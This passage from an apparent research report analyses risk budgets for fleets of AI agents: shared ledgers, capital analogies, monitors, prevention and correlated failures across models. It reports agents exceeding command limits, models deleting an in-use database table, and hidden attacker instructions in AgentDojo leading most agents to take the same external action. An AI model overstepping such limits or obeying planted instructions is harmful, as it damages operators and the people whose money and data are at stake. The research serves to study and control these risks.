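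Accounts and incident records are one substitute for share prices. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) built a bank measure from financial statements because they thought SRISK relied too much on share prices. Agents' records could show the money and permissions each one controls, much as a balance sheet shows leverage. Stress tests look more promising. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banks against the same severe scenarios and required ten to raise $74.6 billion in total. Acharya and colleagues regard those tests as another way to estimate SES. Running copies of agents through a simulated crisis is far easier than testing a bank this way, and could be repeated after every update. The simulation would measure each agent's loss in the chosen crisis, but not the probability of that crisis, which the charge also requires.

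### Whether money can stand behind an agent

SES and SRISK measure a shortage of capital, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have nothing equivalent to capital. They give three reasons:

- Capital and losses share a unit, but no defensible exchange rate turns a leaked customer record or a breach of the rules into dollars.
- A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it occurs. The protection around an agent consists of human review, rollback, restricted permissions and the like, and spare reviewers can't do the job of a missing rollback.
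- Capital makes good a loss after the event, but some harm is irreversible.

The third reason, which they consider impossible to fix, conflates harms that money can compensate with harms that it can't. Their examples include a payment that no one can claw back. A bank can't recover its money from a bankrupt borrower either, but its capital covers the loss without reversing it. A reserve works in much the same way for a mistaken payment or a bad supplier order, because money can compensate whoever bears the loss. Money can't compensate for a death, or for a leak that exposes a secret informant.

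The problem of units is real but not unique to agents. Courts and insurers routinely put prices on injuries and breaches of privacy. Nagaraj and Lee are right that any such price contains a value judgement. A regulator can publish that judgement and let people dispute it, which is better than hiding it in a formula. Nagaraj and Lee also show, using reviewers and rollbacks, that one safeguard can't replace another, but a reserve of money could still be held alongside them.

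Unlike a reserve, a bond gives an agent's owner a reason to prevent even harm that no payment could repair. The owner deposits a sum and forfeits it if the agent causes a specified harm. The sum can be smaller than the harm, as long as it is large enough to change the owner's decisions. A bond won't help if the harm comes from a fault in a model that the owner bought and can't inspect, and it won't deter outside attackers.

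Insurance lets owners share the cost of rare losses, and an insurer can refuse to cover an agent without proper safeguards. But the insurer then takes on the fleet's joint risk. For the fleet of 100 agents, expected claims are the same whether the agents fail independently or partly through the common shock, so an insurer that set premiums from individual failure rates would charge the same in both cases. With the shock, however, it could need nearly twelve times as much capital to back the policies. Compulsory insurance therefore moves the risk budget to the insurer, whose capital has to cover the shock.

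Reserves and insurance also pay after harm has spread. In the ring of three agents, they make up the fund that needed 200. Human review and restricted permissions act before the losses combine, so they can keep a mistake of 100 from growing. These safeguards cost money, so an operator can compare them with reserves by price, even though their effects don't simply add. But the comparison works only for harm that money can compensate. An agent that orders supplies and handles medical records would need two budgets, one in money for the orders and one for the probability of a leak, and unspent money in the first could not justify a higher probability in the second.

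## The case for one running account that refuses the excess

Fees and charges affect how much an owner wants to run an agent, but they don't stop any particular action. When the price alert arrives, all fifty purchasing agents can place their orders before anyone recalculates a charge. Mohammadi therefore argues for enforcing the budget just before each action takes effect, because the action may be impossible to reverse afterwards. His ledger refuses any action that would take the fleet's committed exposure over the budget.

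A ledger counts orders as they arrive, so it needs no forecast of how many agents will act at once. By contrast, caps that sum to the budget allow for the worst case, and Euler charges depend on an estimate of joint losses. With a ledger, fifty orders in a minute are no harder to contain than fifty spread over a day. This is an advantage if, as Mohammadi finds in public records of agent runs, agents in the same situation often take the same action. But a ledger can't predict how the actions it admits will turn out. If they all go badly for the same reason, losses stay within the budget only if the charges already allowed for that.

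### Why each agent's own check is not enough

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves by counterexample that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10 and nothing spent, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks, for a total of 12. This happens even though both checks work correctly, because neither agent's records contain the total.

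Showing agents the running total reduces overspending but doesn't reliably prevent it. Heng tested this on TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of AI agents with separate roles, here a planner, an executor and a verifier. In one task the whole team could run at most 20 commands. Teams without a shared check exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When Heng showed them the live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, no run went over. Fixed caps of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also worked, as expected, since they sum to 20.

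A hard stop at 20 predictably produces 20 commands. The more useful findings are that showing teams the count did not prevent overruns and that the hard stop did not make the work worse. Teams with the hard stop averaged 0.874 out of 1 on the task, compared with 0.860 for teams without it. There were only five runs of each version, all on one model. If enforcement were no better than showing the count, a gap of four overruns to none would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

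An earlier version of Heng's experiment failed because the software enforced a limit on a quantity close to the one that mattered, but not the same. Teams issued 22 to 67 commands against the limit of 20. Any operator could run into this problem if their ledger counts the wrong quantity.

### How the ledger admits an action

Mohammadi calls his version an irreversibility budget, because it charges for the loss that would remain after every available remedy. A draft order that the company can cancel, a completed order and a signed long-term contract may all have the same face value, but they leave very different losses behind. The charge for action e is

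c_γ(e) = VaR_γ(loss remaining after action e and any cancellation, refund or other recovery),

with γ = 95% in the simulation. A pricing service outside the agent's control sets this figure from a specification of the tool that the agent is using. The agent can't set or change it. If the service can't identify the type of action, it charges for the most expensive type that fits.

The ledger holds nested accounts for the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the owner. Each account ℓ has its own budget B_ℓ and two running totals, one for reserved exposure and one for committed exposure. The ledger admits an action only if

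reserved_ℓ + committed_ℓ + c_γ(e) ≤ B_ℓ

for every account on the path from the agent to the owner. An action then goes through up to two steps:

1. Reserve. Before the action, the ledger checks all the accounts. If every one has room, it adds the charge to their reserved totals.
2. Confirm or cancel. If the action takes effect, the ledger moves the charge to the committed totals. If the agent abandons the action, or someone successfully undoes it, the ledger gives the charge back.

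Suppose an agent wants to place a $30,000 order with a charge of $15,600. Its own account has $20,000 left and the owner's has $40,000, but the workflow's has only $12,000. The ledger refuses the order and changes none of the balances. A manager can still approve it, but the charge then goes to a separate allowance for exceptions, so the extra risk stays visible.

The ledger must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, under a lock that keeps other agents from interrupting. Without the lock, several agents can check the same balance, all find enough room, and all go ahead before any of them records its spending. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which AI agents overran a budget, describes this failure.

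A reservation also helps when nobody knows whether an action went through, such as after a dropped connection. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves the most an operation could use and, if the outcome stays unclear, counts that maximum against the budget. Its budgets cover computing resources, but the same rule would suit payments. Recording a payment late doesn't undo it, so the cautious assumption is that it went through.

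These rules guarantee that the charges never sum to more than the budget if every action goes through the ledger and all the accounts stay consistent. Whether actual losses stay within the budget depends on the charges. Speed is unlikely to be a problem on one machine, where reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second in Mohammadi's test. But that test kept everything in memory, and a ledger that survives crashes or spans several machines would be slower.

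### The purchasing fleet with a ledger

Mohammadi simulated the fleet of fifty agents over 1,000 time steps. In an ordinary step each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, but during a 50-step burst after the price alert the chance is 5%. The agents therefore propose about 24 orders in the ordinary steps and 125 in the burst. The median order is about $15,000. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the loss exceeds 52% of the value in only one case in twenty, so the charge is 52% of the order's value.

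Exposure exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs with per-agent limits alone, but in none with the ledger. It averaged 2.4 times the tolerance under per-agent limits and settled near 0.48 times with the ledger. In larger fleets, exposure stayed at about 0.48 times the tolerance with the ledger, while under per-agent limits it reached 9.7 times with 200 agents and 48 times with a thousand.

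The figure of 0.48 is 25/52, because the orders in a full ledger are charged at 52% of their value and lose 25% on average. The simulation shows that the bookkeeping works when the charges are right, but not whether anyone could get them right in practice.

A simpler alternative is a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. If losses are visible instantly, they end at 1.03 times the tolerance, and none of the tolerance goes unused. If losses take 50 steps to appear, they end at 2.2 times the tolerance, because the orders have already gone out by the time the breaker trips. The delayed case seems more realistic, since companies often learn only weeks later what they can recover from an order.

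A ledger is also more flexible than fixed shares, because any agent can use budget that the others haven't used. An equal split would give each agent $5,000, enough for an order of about $9,600, and most orders are larger than that.

### The work it refuses

With the budget equal to the tolerance, the ledger admitted every routine order placed before the burst but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Halving the budget still let through 93% of routine orders, so the refusals fall mostly on bursts. This is appropriate if the burst is a mistake. In the purchasing example, though, buying early was sensible for each agent, so the company loses many good purchases. Once the burst has used up the budget, routine orders must also wait for the next window.

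Enlarging the budget recovers some of this work, but the risk of an overrun grew once the budget passed about one and a half times the tolerance. Losses under a full ledger average only 48% of its budget, so setting the budget at twice the tolerance would bring average losses to about 0.96 times the tolerance. That leaves almost no margin, and Mohammadi found that up to a third of runs went over.

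Nested accounts are a better remedy when only part of the fleet is at fault. In one test, an out-of-control workflow crowded out a normal one, which completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the owner's budget raised that to 89%. In another test, an authority that could approve up to 50 extra actions per window restored later traffic to 93% but added $75,000 of exposure.

The basic rule also serves agents in the order they ask, so a trivial purchase in the morning can use budget that an urgent one needs at noon. Mohammadi suggests giving low-value spenders lower priority as the budget runs down, but that requires knowing what each action is worth. An operator could instead use Euler charges to discourage low-value work and keep the ledger as a hard limit on the total.

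### When the charges are wrong

The ledger fails worst when a shared event changes how much the company can recover. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the event that triggered the burst also lowered average recovery from 75% to 25%. Orders then lost an average of 75% of their value, but the ledger still charged 52%. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the ledger's balance stayed within budget. At these rates, average losses pass the tolerance once orders hit by the event make up about 54% of a full ledger. So the ledger handles the burst of orders that defeats the per-agent limits, but it can still fail if the same cause makes those orders lose more.

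The ledger could raise its charges when it detects such an event, but detection has to be almost immediate. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still went over budget, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. The burst brings about 2.5 orders per step, and at the median order size their charges would fill an empty ledger in about thirteen steps. Routine orders will usually have used part of the budget already, so little is left after ten steps.

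Ordinary errors in the charges matter too, and charges that are too low are harder to notice than charges that are too high. When Mohammadi halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance without any warning from the ledger. When he quadrupled them, the agents could execute only 5% of the value they proposed, a serious loss but one that somebody would notice. Wrong labels did even more damage. When the ledger treated final transfers as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Careful labelling is still worth the effort, because a ledger that distinguished refundable from final orders let through 1.8 times as much value as a limit on face value.

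### Why VaR charges do not simply add

Even if each VaR charge is right for its own action, the sum of the charges may be a poor estimate of their combined risk. For the purchasing fleet, the sum is too high. A full ledger contains about 28 orders of $17,000, and if their losses are independent, their joint VaR at the 95% level is about $142,000, well below the $250,000 charged.

For rare, large losses, the ledger instead charges too little. If an action fails 4% of the time, like each agent in the earlier pair, the ledger would charge nothing for it at the 95% level and admit any number of such actions. If each failure costs $100,000, an ES charge of $80,000 per action would allow only three in a $250,000 budget.

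The sum of ES charges is also meaningful. For a fixed set of actions, keeping that sum within the budget provides the same guarantee as ES caps that add up to the budget, but without fixing each agent's share.

The guarantee has a gap, because a ledger sets its charges one after another as news arrives. Suppose that on half of all mornings the next action is certain to lose 1 unit, and on the other half it loses 5 units with probability 1%. Its ES at the 95% level is 1 on either kind of morning, so the ledger always charges 1. Seen from the night before, the worst 5% of cases contain 0.5% with a loss of 5 and 4.5% with a loss of 1, for an ES of 1.4. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a measure without this problem,

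(1/θ) log E[exp(θL)],

where a larger θ puts more weight on large losses. The measure has a different drawback. It is not subadditive, so for losses that rise together the separate figures can sum to less than the joint risk.

There is also a way to keep quantile charges and sum them safely. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, requires each charge c_s to cover its action's loss L_s with probability at least 1 − α_s, given everything known at the time, and requires the α_s to sum to no more than α. By the union bound,

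P(total loss ≤ total charges) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds however the losses depend on one another, but the confidence level for each action must rise with the number of actions. For twenty orders and α = 5%, each charge must cover its loss with probability 99.75%.

The table applies the three kinds of charge to Mohammadi's purchasing fleet, each calculated at the ordinary recovery rates. The last column shows what happens if every order in a full ledger falls in the shared event.

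| Charge on each order | Share of order value | Orders that fill a $250,000 budget | Average loss in the shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | 52.0% | $481,000 | $361,000 |
| ES at 95% | 59.5% | $420,000 | $315,000 |
| Quantile at 99.75% | 72.1% | $347,000 | $260,000 |

Every row exceeds the tolerance. Switching from VaR to ES reduces the overrun but doesn't prevent it, because the main error is in the loss data behind the charge, which come from ordinary days and include no case in which recovery collapses. If the data included such events, and even one order in twenty fell in one, the ES charge would be at least 75% of the order's value, because ES at the 95% level is at least the average loss over any 5% of cases. That charge would keep the average loss in the event within the tolerance, but on ordinary days a full ledger would lose no more than a third of the tolerance on average.

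### Charges that rise with shared exposure

A less wasteful answer is to raise the charge as related orders accumulate. Chen's theory paper shows how to do this consistently. Let E be the exposure that the agents have already built up within some group of related actions, and let Φ(E) be the total charge for it. An action that adds ΔE then pays

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E).

When the ledger adds up these charges, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the final and initial values of Φ. Splitting a purchase into smaller ones therefore does not change the total charge. If Φ gets steeper as E grows, each further order in the group adds a larger charge than the last.

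Suppose the purchasing company charges its budget 52% of the first $100,000 of orders that depend on any one supplier and 90% of the rest. If all the orders depend on the same supplier, the budget is full at $320,000 of orders, and a collapse in recovery costs $240,000 on average, just within the tolerance. If the agents spread their orders evenly over five suppliers, they can place $481,000 of orders. The ledger doesn't have to detect the event, so a delay does no harm. But the company has to know in advance which orders could fail from the same cause. It can look up each order's supplier, but it may not know that five suppliers all depend on the same port.

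Chen also built a working version for single actions. It compares each action with a fixed safe alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, and deducts the difference in risk from the budget. If the remaining budget can't cover the difference, the system takes the safe alternative or asks a person, which disrupts the work less than a plain denial. The budget needed to allow half of the agents' proposed consequential actions, on a weighted measure, was 289 units in a simulated refund desk and 6,457 in a database, so an operator can't copy a budget from one setting to another.

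In Chen's live test of three language models on two database tasks, a budget of 500 units prevented all losses in all 30 runs. The charge for each harmful action was more than ten times that budget, so the system was bound to refuse it. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in every run, and the third did so in two runs out of five. A budget that leaves room for useful work can also permit one very harmful action.

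### Setting the limit from past runs

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, avoid pricing actions at all. Their system gives each proposed action a risk score and stops the agent when the score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, they replay n recorded runs and count how many would have included a harm from a fixed list before the system stepped in. They then take the most permissive threshold for which

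(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the probability of a listed harm in the next run is at most α, averaged over the possible sets of recorded runs. For α = 5% and 492 recorded runs, the rule allows at most 23 of them to be harmful.

With that setting, harm occurred in 3.5% of test runs for one model and 4.1% for another, compared with 13.3% and 22.5% without the system. But the first model finished only 17% of its tasks without handing over to a person, down from 44%, and the second finished almost none.

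Yu and colleagues also tested a limit on harmful actions as a share of all actions. The limit kept that share below 5%, yet harm occurred in 13.3% of the first model's runs and 15.4% of the second's. A run can include a leak and still have a low share of harmful actions if most of its steps are harmless. A budget therefore has to add up harm over the whole run.

Yu and colleagues' guarantee covers one agent at a time, and only on average, so it doesn't limit how many agents in a fleet cause harm on the same day.

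## The case for reducing what the agents share

Dividing a budget among agents sets how much of it each may use, but does not by itself make a shared fault rarer or less harmful. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board writing in a personal capacity, would therefore address the fault directly. They want policy to limit how far agents depend on any single foundation model. They also want operators to make agents unable to take irreversible harmful actions, because a monitor may notice such an action only after it has taken effect.

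### The shock that averaging leaves behind

The argument against sharing rests on their Theorem 2.4, the earlier result that the ES of a growing fleet's average loss approaches Mp/(1 − α) + μ. As before, M is a common shock's average cost per agent, p is its probability, at most 1 − α, and μ is the mean of the agents' own losses. To prove the result, write agent i's loss as

L_i = a_i M S + ξ_i.

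S equals 1 if the shock occurs and 0 otherwise, a_i is agent i's exposure to it, scaled so that the exposures average 1, and ξ_i is the agent's own loss. These own losses are independent of the shock and of each other, and all have the same distribution, with finite variance. The proof takes four steps:

1. Average the losses over all n agents. The shock contributes MS, whatever n is, and the rest is the average of the ξ_i.
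2. As n grows, the law of large numbers brings the average of the ξ_i to μ. The fleet's average loss approaches MS + μ, which is M + μ if the shock occurs and μ if it doesn't.
3. ES follows. If two random losses differ by d on average, ignoring sign, their ES figures differ by at most d/(1 − α). So the ES of the average loss approaches the ES of MS + μ.
4. Because p is at most 1 − α, every shock falls within the worst 1 − α of cases and shocks make up a fraction p/(1 − α) of them. The ES of MS + μ is therefore Mp/(1 − α) + μ.

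Suppose a shock has a probability of 0.5% and adds a loss of 100 per agent to the agents' own losses, which average 1. Half of the worst 1% of days are then shock days, on which the average agent loses 101. On the other half it loses 1. ES at the 99% level is therefore 51 per agent, compared with an expected loss of 1.5, and even a fleet of a million agents would not lower it. Without the shock, ES per agent in a very large fleet would be close to 1.

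The gap was smaller in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 256 customer-service agents. Risk per agent was $782 when the agents shared a model and $153 when they were independent, compared with $2,245 for one agent alone. Each agent takes 12 consequential steps per session, and 3% of sessions come under attack. An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the loss from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions, and they tend to coincide when agents share a model. The figures are illustrative and leave out irreversible transfers, so they support the case for limiting shared models but not the case for prevention.

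### Controls that come too late

The case for prevention comes from Theorem 2.11. Suppose that a fraction g of the fleet is exposed to the shock. An exposed agent takes an irreversible action, which does harm H, with probability q_1 if the shock occurs and q_0 if it doesn't. The other agents take it with probability q_0 in either case. Prevention, such as withdrawing a permission, removes a fraction c of the extra probability q_1 − q_0. As the fleet grows, the ES of its average irreversible harm approaches

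Hq_0 + Hg(q_1 − q_0)(1 − c) × p/(1 − α).

The proof follows the same four steps. Once S is known, the agents act independently. The share that takes the action therefore settles at one of two values, and all the shocks fall in the tail.

The formula doesn't include fleet size or detection quality. An audit that finds a deleted database an hour later doesn't change the probability that an agent would delete it. The shock's part of the floor shrinks only if fewer agents are exposed or prevention improves. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, H is 1, q_1 is 50%, q_0 is 1%, p is 3% and the level is 95%. With every agent exposed and no prevention, the floor is 0.304. Halving the exposed fraction lowers it to 0.157, and so does preventing half of the extra actions. Doing both lowers it to about 0.08.

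### Living with the floor

An operator can budget for a floor of 51 per agent. A budget of 5,100 has room for just under 100 agents. If the operator halves what each agent can lose in a shock, for example by lowering its order limit, the floor drops to 26 and the budget has room for about 195. Removing the shock entirely would make room for roughly 50 times the original fleet. Reducing what the agents share is very valuable to an operator who wants a large fleet, but an operator with a small fleet can stay within budget without it.

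Nagaraj and Lee would probably accept much of this. Their test for an acceptable fleet includes limits on its joint risk, and they advise operators to count the common shock in full and pool only the agents' own losses. They object to budgets that assume independence. But their preface lists limits on an agent's reach among the controls that do nothing for shared, irreversible harm. This is hard to reconcile with their formulas, in which the shock's part of the floor falls in proportion to M or H, or with a later chapter that counts a hard cap on a trading agent's order size as prevention.

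Dividing the budget can also reduce sharing indirectly, because Euler charges, like crisis charges, are lower for agents that are more independent of the others. In the example above, moving one agent to an unrelated but equally reliable model would cut its charge from 51 to 1.5. Nagaraj and Lee prefer a mandatory minimum level of prevention, arguing that owners ignore the harm they pass on to others. Nagaraj and Lee call this a Pigouvian externality, but the standard remedy for one is a charge equal to the harm. A mandate would be safer if nobody could estimate that charge.

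Deliberate attacks strengthen the case for a smaller fleet. A shared model is a more valuable target when more agents run on it, so Nagaraj and Lee let the probability of an attack rise with the size of the fleet. In their example, the floor per agent is 0.16 for a single agent, 0.65 for a fleet of 50 and 1.15 for a fleet of 100, so halving a fleet of 100 would cut the total from 115 to 32.5. However, an attacker cares about everyone who uses the model, so a company that shrinks its own fleet does little to make the target less attractive if thousands of others run the same model.

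### What review can intercept

Detection has no effect in Theorem 2.11 because the theorem assumes detection happens after the action. A companion result for a single agent assumes that human review cannot stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review can block some of these actions, it can partly replace prevention. In their own simulation, reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, and with enough review the probability of an irreversible transfer getting through falls below the tolerance of one in 1,000 sessions.

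Their figures suggest how effective review would have to be to meet a limit on ES as well. In the worst case they consider, irreversible transfers alone produce an ES of $147,979 at the 99% level, against a limit of $2,500. These transfers occur in about 0.6% of sessions, so all of them fall within the worst 1%. If review catches large and small transfers equally often, ES is proportional to the share that gets through. Stopping 90% of them would leave an ES of about $14,800. Review would have to stop at least 98.3% to meet the limit.

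That standard is demanding, but so is the alternative. When Nagaraj and Lee assume that only prevention can stop these transfers, their lowest-cost acceptable plan sets prevention at about 99%, even though it has the highest unit cost of the three safeguards. The best reply is that small error rates add up at scale. Even when review works at full capacity in the simulation, an irreversible transfer gets through in about 0.066% of sessions, or about 660 sessions a year for a company that runs a million. An agent without permission to make transfers can't make one unless it finds a way around the restriction.

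Timing matters more than whether a control counts as review or prevention. A live monitor needs time to detect a problem and react, about 3.55 seconds in one of Nagaraj and Lee's trading examples. It can't stop a payment that becomes final immediately, but it might stop one that the bank holds for a minute. Nagaraj and Lee count this delay as prevention. They also count a rule that a clinician must approve an AI system's urgent recommendations before anyone acts on them, although most people would call that human review.

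Mohammadi's ledger also counts as prevention under this definition because it blocks orders before they are sent, so the two views are closer than they first appear. Theorem 2.11 rules out relying on controls that act only once the harm is irreversible, which is sound advice but follows almost directly from the definition.

### When several models help

Nagaraj and Lee call two agents on different base models "a materially safer pair" than two otherwise identical agents that share one. They want operators to keep a register of the models, prompts and tools each agent depends on. How much a second model helps depends on the level at which the operator measures ES and on whether the models fail separately.

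The table extends the earlier example to a very large fleet, split equally among several models. Each model has a 0.5% chance of a shock in which each of its agents loses 100. In the last column, a flaw common to all the models causes one fifth of each model's shocks.

| Models in the fleet | ES per agent at 99%, models fail independently | ES per agent at 99%, models share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
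| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

Adding a second model doesn't change ES at the 99% level, because shocks become about twice as frequent but half as large, and all of them still fall within the worst 1% of days. Yet if the two models fail independently, the chance of a shock hitting the whole fleet falls from 0.5% to 0.0025%. An operator who looked only at ES at 99% would miss this improvement, whereas ES at 99.9% would drop from 101 to about 52.

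Shared flaws are a realistic worry. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that defects in a large model can pass to every smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it). Buying from several suppliers would not help if all their models descended from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that using several models is "not a panacea". Developers may have to aim for diversity deliberately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety. Even models with unrelated flaws may not be enough, because agents can create joint risk by responding to one another, as Nagaraj and Lee show.

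There is also a case for keeping a single model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have exaggerated the harm of using one algorithm throughout a field such as hiring. One of its points is that, with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. This is weak support for sharing a model across a fleet of agents. The fleet's expected loss is also the same in every row of the table, at 1.5 per agent, but a risk budget depends on how the losses cluster.

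Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that problems may be easier to find and correct in one system than in the combined results of many, and this point does apply here. If an operator concentrates its testing on one model and halves the probability of a shock, ES falls to 26, about the same as with four models that fail independently. To match ten such models, the operator would have to cut the probability from 0.5% to about 0.11%. Diversity is the better choice if testing can't achieve that reduction, or if nobody could tell whether it had.

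An operator can also reduce what the agents share without using a second model. Nagaraj and Lee note that releasing an update in stages lowers the fraction of the fleet exposed to it. If all the shocks in the example came from faulty updates, and each reached only a tenth of the agents before someone noticed, ES would fall from 51 to 6, which is lower than with ten models. The expected loss would also fall, from 1.5 to 1.05. But a staged release works only if the fault appears early, and it doesn't protect against an attack that already works on every copy of the current version.

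## How strongly do AI agents fail together?

An operator's gain from adding a second model, and its loss from wrongly assuming that agents fail independently, both depend on how often its agents fail on the same day. Few loss records from large fleets have been published, so most of the evidence comes from substitutes such as exam questions, forecasts, simulated markets and recorded test runs. Nearly all of it shows that failures are strongly correlated when agents face the same task. There is much less evidence on how often agents in a fleet face the same task, or on the rare days when most of them fail.

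### What ten copies of a model are worth

Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of agents, meaning the number of independent agents whose average would be as reliable. By the formula given earlier, the average of N errors with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]. Setting this equal to σ²/N_eff, the variance for N_eff independent errors, gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

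Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ for small language models that answer factual questions and bet on their answers. Separate runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

independent forecasters. More copies hardly help, because N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.5. In simulated prediction markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, the market was right on 66% to 70% of questions. A single agent working alone was right on 70%.

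Part of this correlation seems to come from preference tuning, a late training step that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models just before and just after this step, and found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. In another test, giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. All the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where shared mistakes are especially likely.

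Copies of a model fail together because they share an underlying error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that estimate unknown quantities. The copies' deviations from their model's average answer to a question were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average answer was itself wrong, and adding copies only brings the group closer to it.

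### Different models, similar mistakes

Mixing models helps, but their errors are still correlated. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In the estimation study, the average across 105 pairs of models was 0.83, but a few very large errors inflated that figure, and more robust measures gave 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and found an average error correlation of 0.77.

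*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On the smaller one, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 5 points on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 on the smaller.

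Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one. Agreement among wrong answers also doesn't measure how often models are wrong at the same time. Such agreement matters most when identical actions make the harm worse, such as when many agents sell the same asset.

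Ross and colleagues found a similar link between capability and correlation in trading. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose significantly with a pair's average capability, whether measured by exam scores or users' ratings. Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.39).

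Ross and colleagues infer that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures, but their data only weakly support this. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so among any seven of them, only three of the 21 pairs share a provider. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the 21 correlations are not independent observations. The researchers removed only the effect of the price gap, so if all the models respond sensibly to analysts' views in the same way, that counts as correlated behaviour.

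Correlation can also depend on which other agents take part. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) uses a game in which 11 players each choose one of two sides and the smaller side wins. When two, three or six of the players ran on frontier models, their choices correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.25, compared with 0.02 or less among the other players. When all 11 ran on frontier models, they herded less.

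### From answers to actions

Tests in which agents carry out work are more relevant to a risk budget than exams, because a wrong exam answer harms nobody. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scored the results with fixed code. When both agents used the same model, one failed 39.4% of tasks and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

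Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between the two agents' failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not reliably weaken it further. Even with different vendors, both agents failed the same task 33.1% of the time, compared with 14.0% if their failures had been independent. One agent handed its work to the other, so bad handoffs could explain some of these joint failures. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in two other setups where the agents never saw each other's work.

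Few operators would let an agent that fails 40% of the time handle money. In a smaller test with a much stronger first agent, the two agents' failure rates were 1.7% and 5.9%. Both agents failed on the same 33 of 1,901 tasks, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Double failures were much rarer than in the earlier test, but they were about 17 times as frequent as expected, up from 2.5 times. These agents also worked in sequence, so handoffs may account for much of the excess.

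Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler studied which actions agents take, using 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. For τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet and used 165 tasks with at least three runs each. The runs agreed far more than chance alone would produce, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the link between tasks and actions. Whether an agent made a payment, a refund or a deletion depended more on the task than on the agent. Some of this agreement is desirable, since any competent agent should refund a customer who is owed a refund. The result supports the ledger's premise that agents in the same situation act alike, but it isn't evidence that they fail in the same way.

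The other benchmark, AgentDojo, tests agents against instructions that an attacker has hidden in material they read. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 35 planted instructions, each with at least 20 runs by agents doing different jobs. On average, an instruction led 84% of a mixed fleet to take the same external action, and the lowest figure was 48%. The 84% could overstate how many agents obeyed the attacker, because the researchers sorted actions into broad classes such as "send" and "pay", and some agents may have sent a message as part of their own job.

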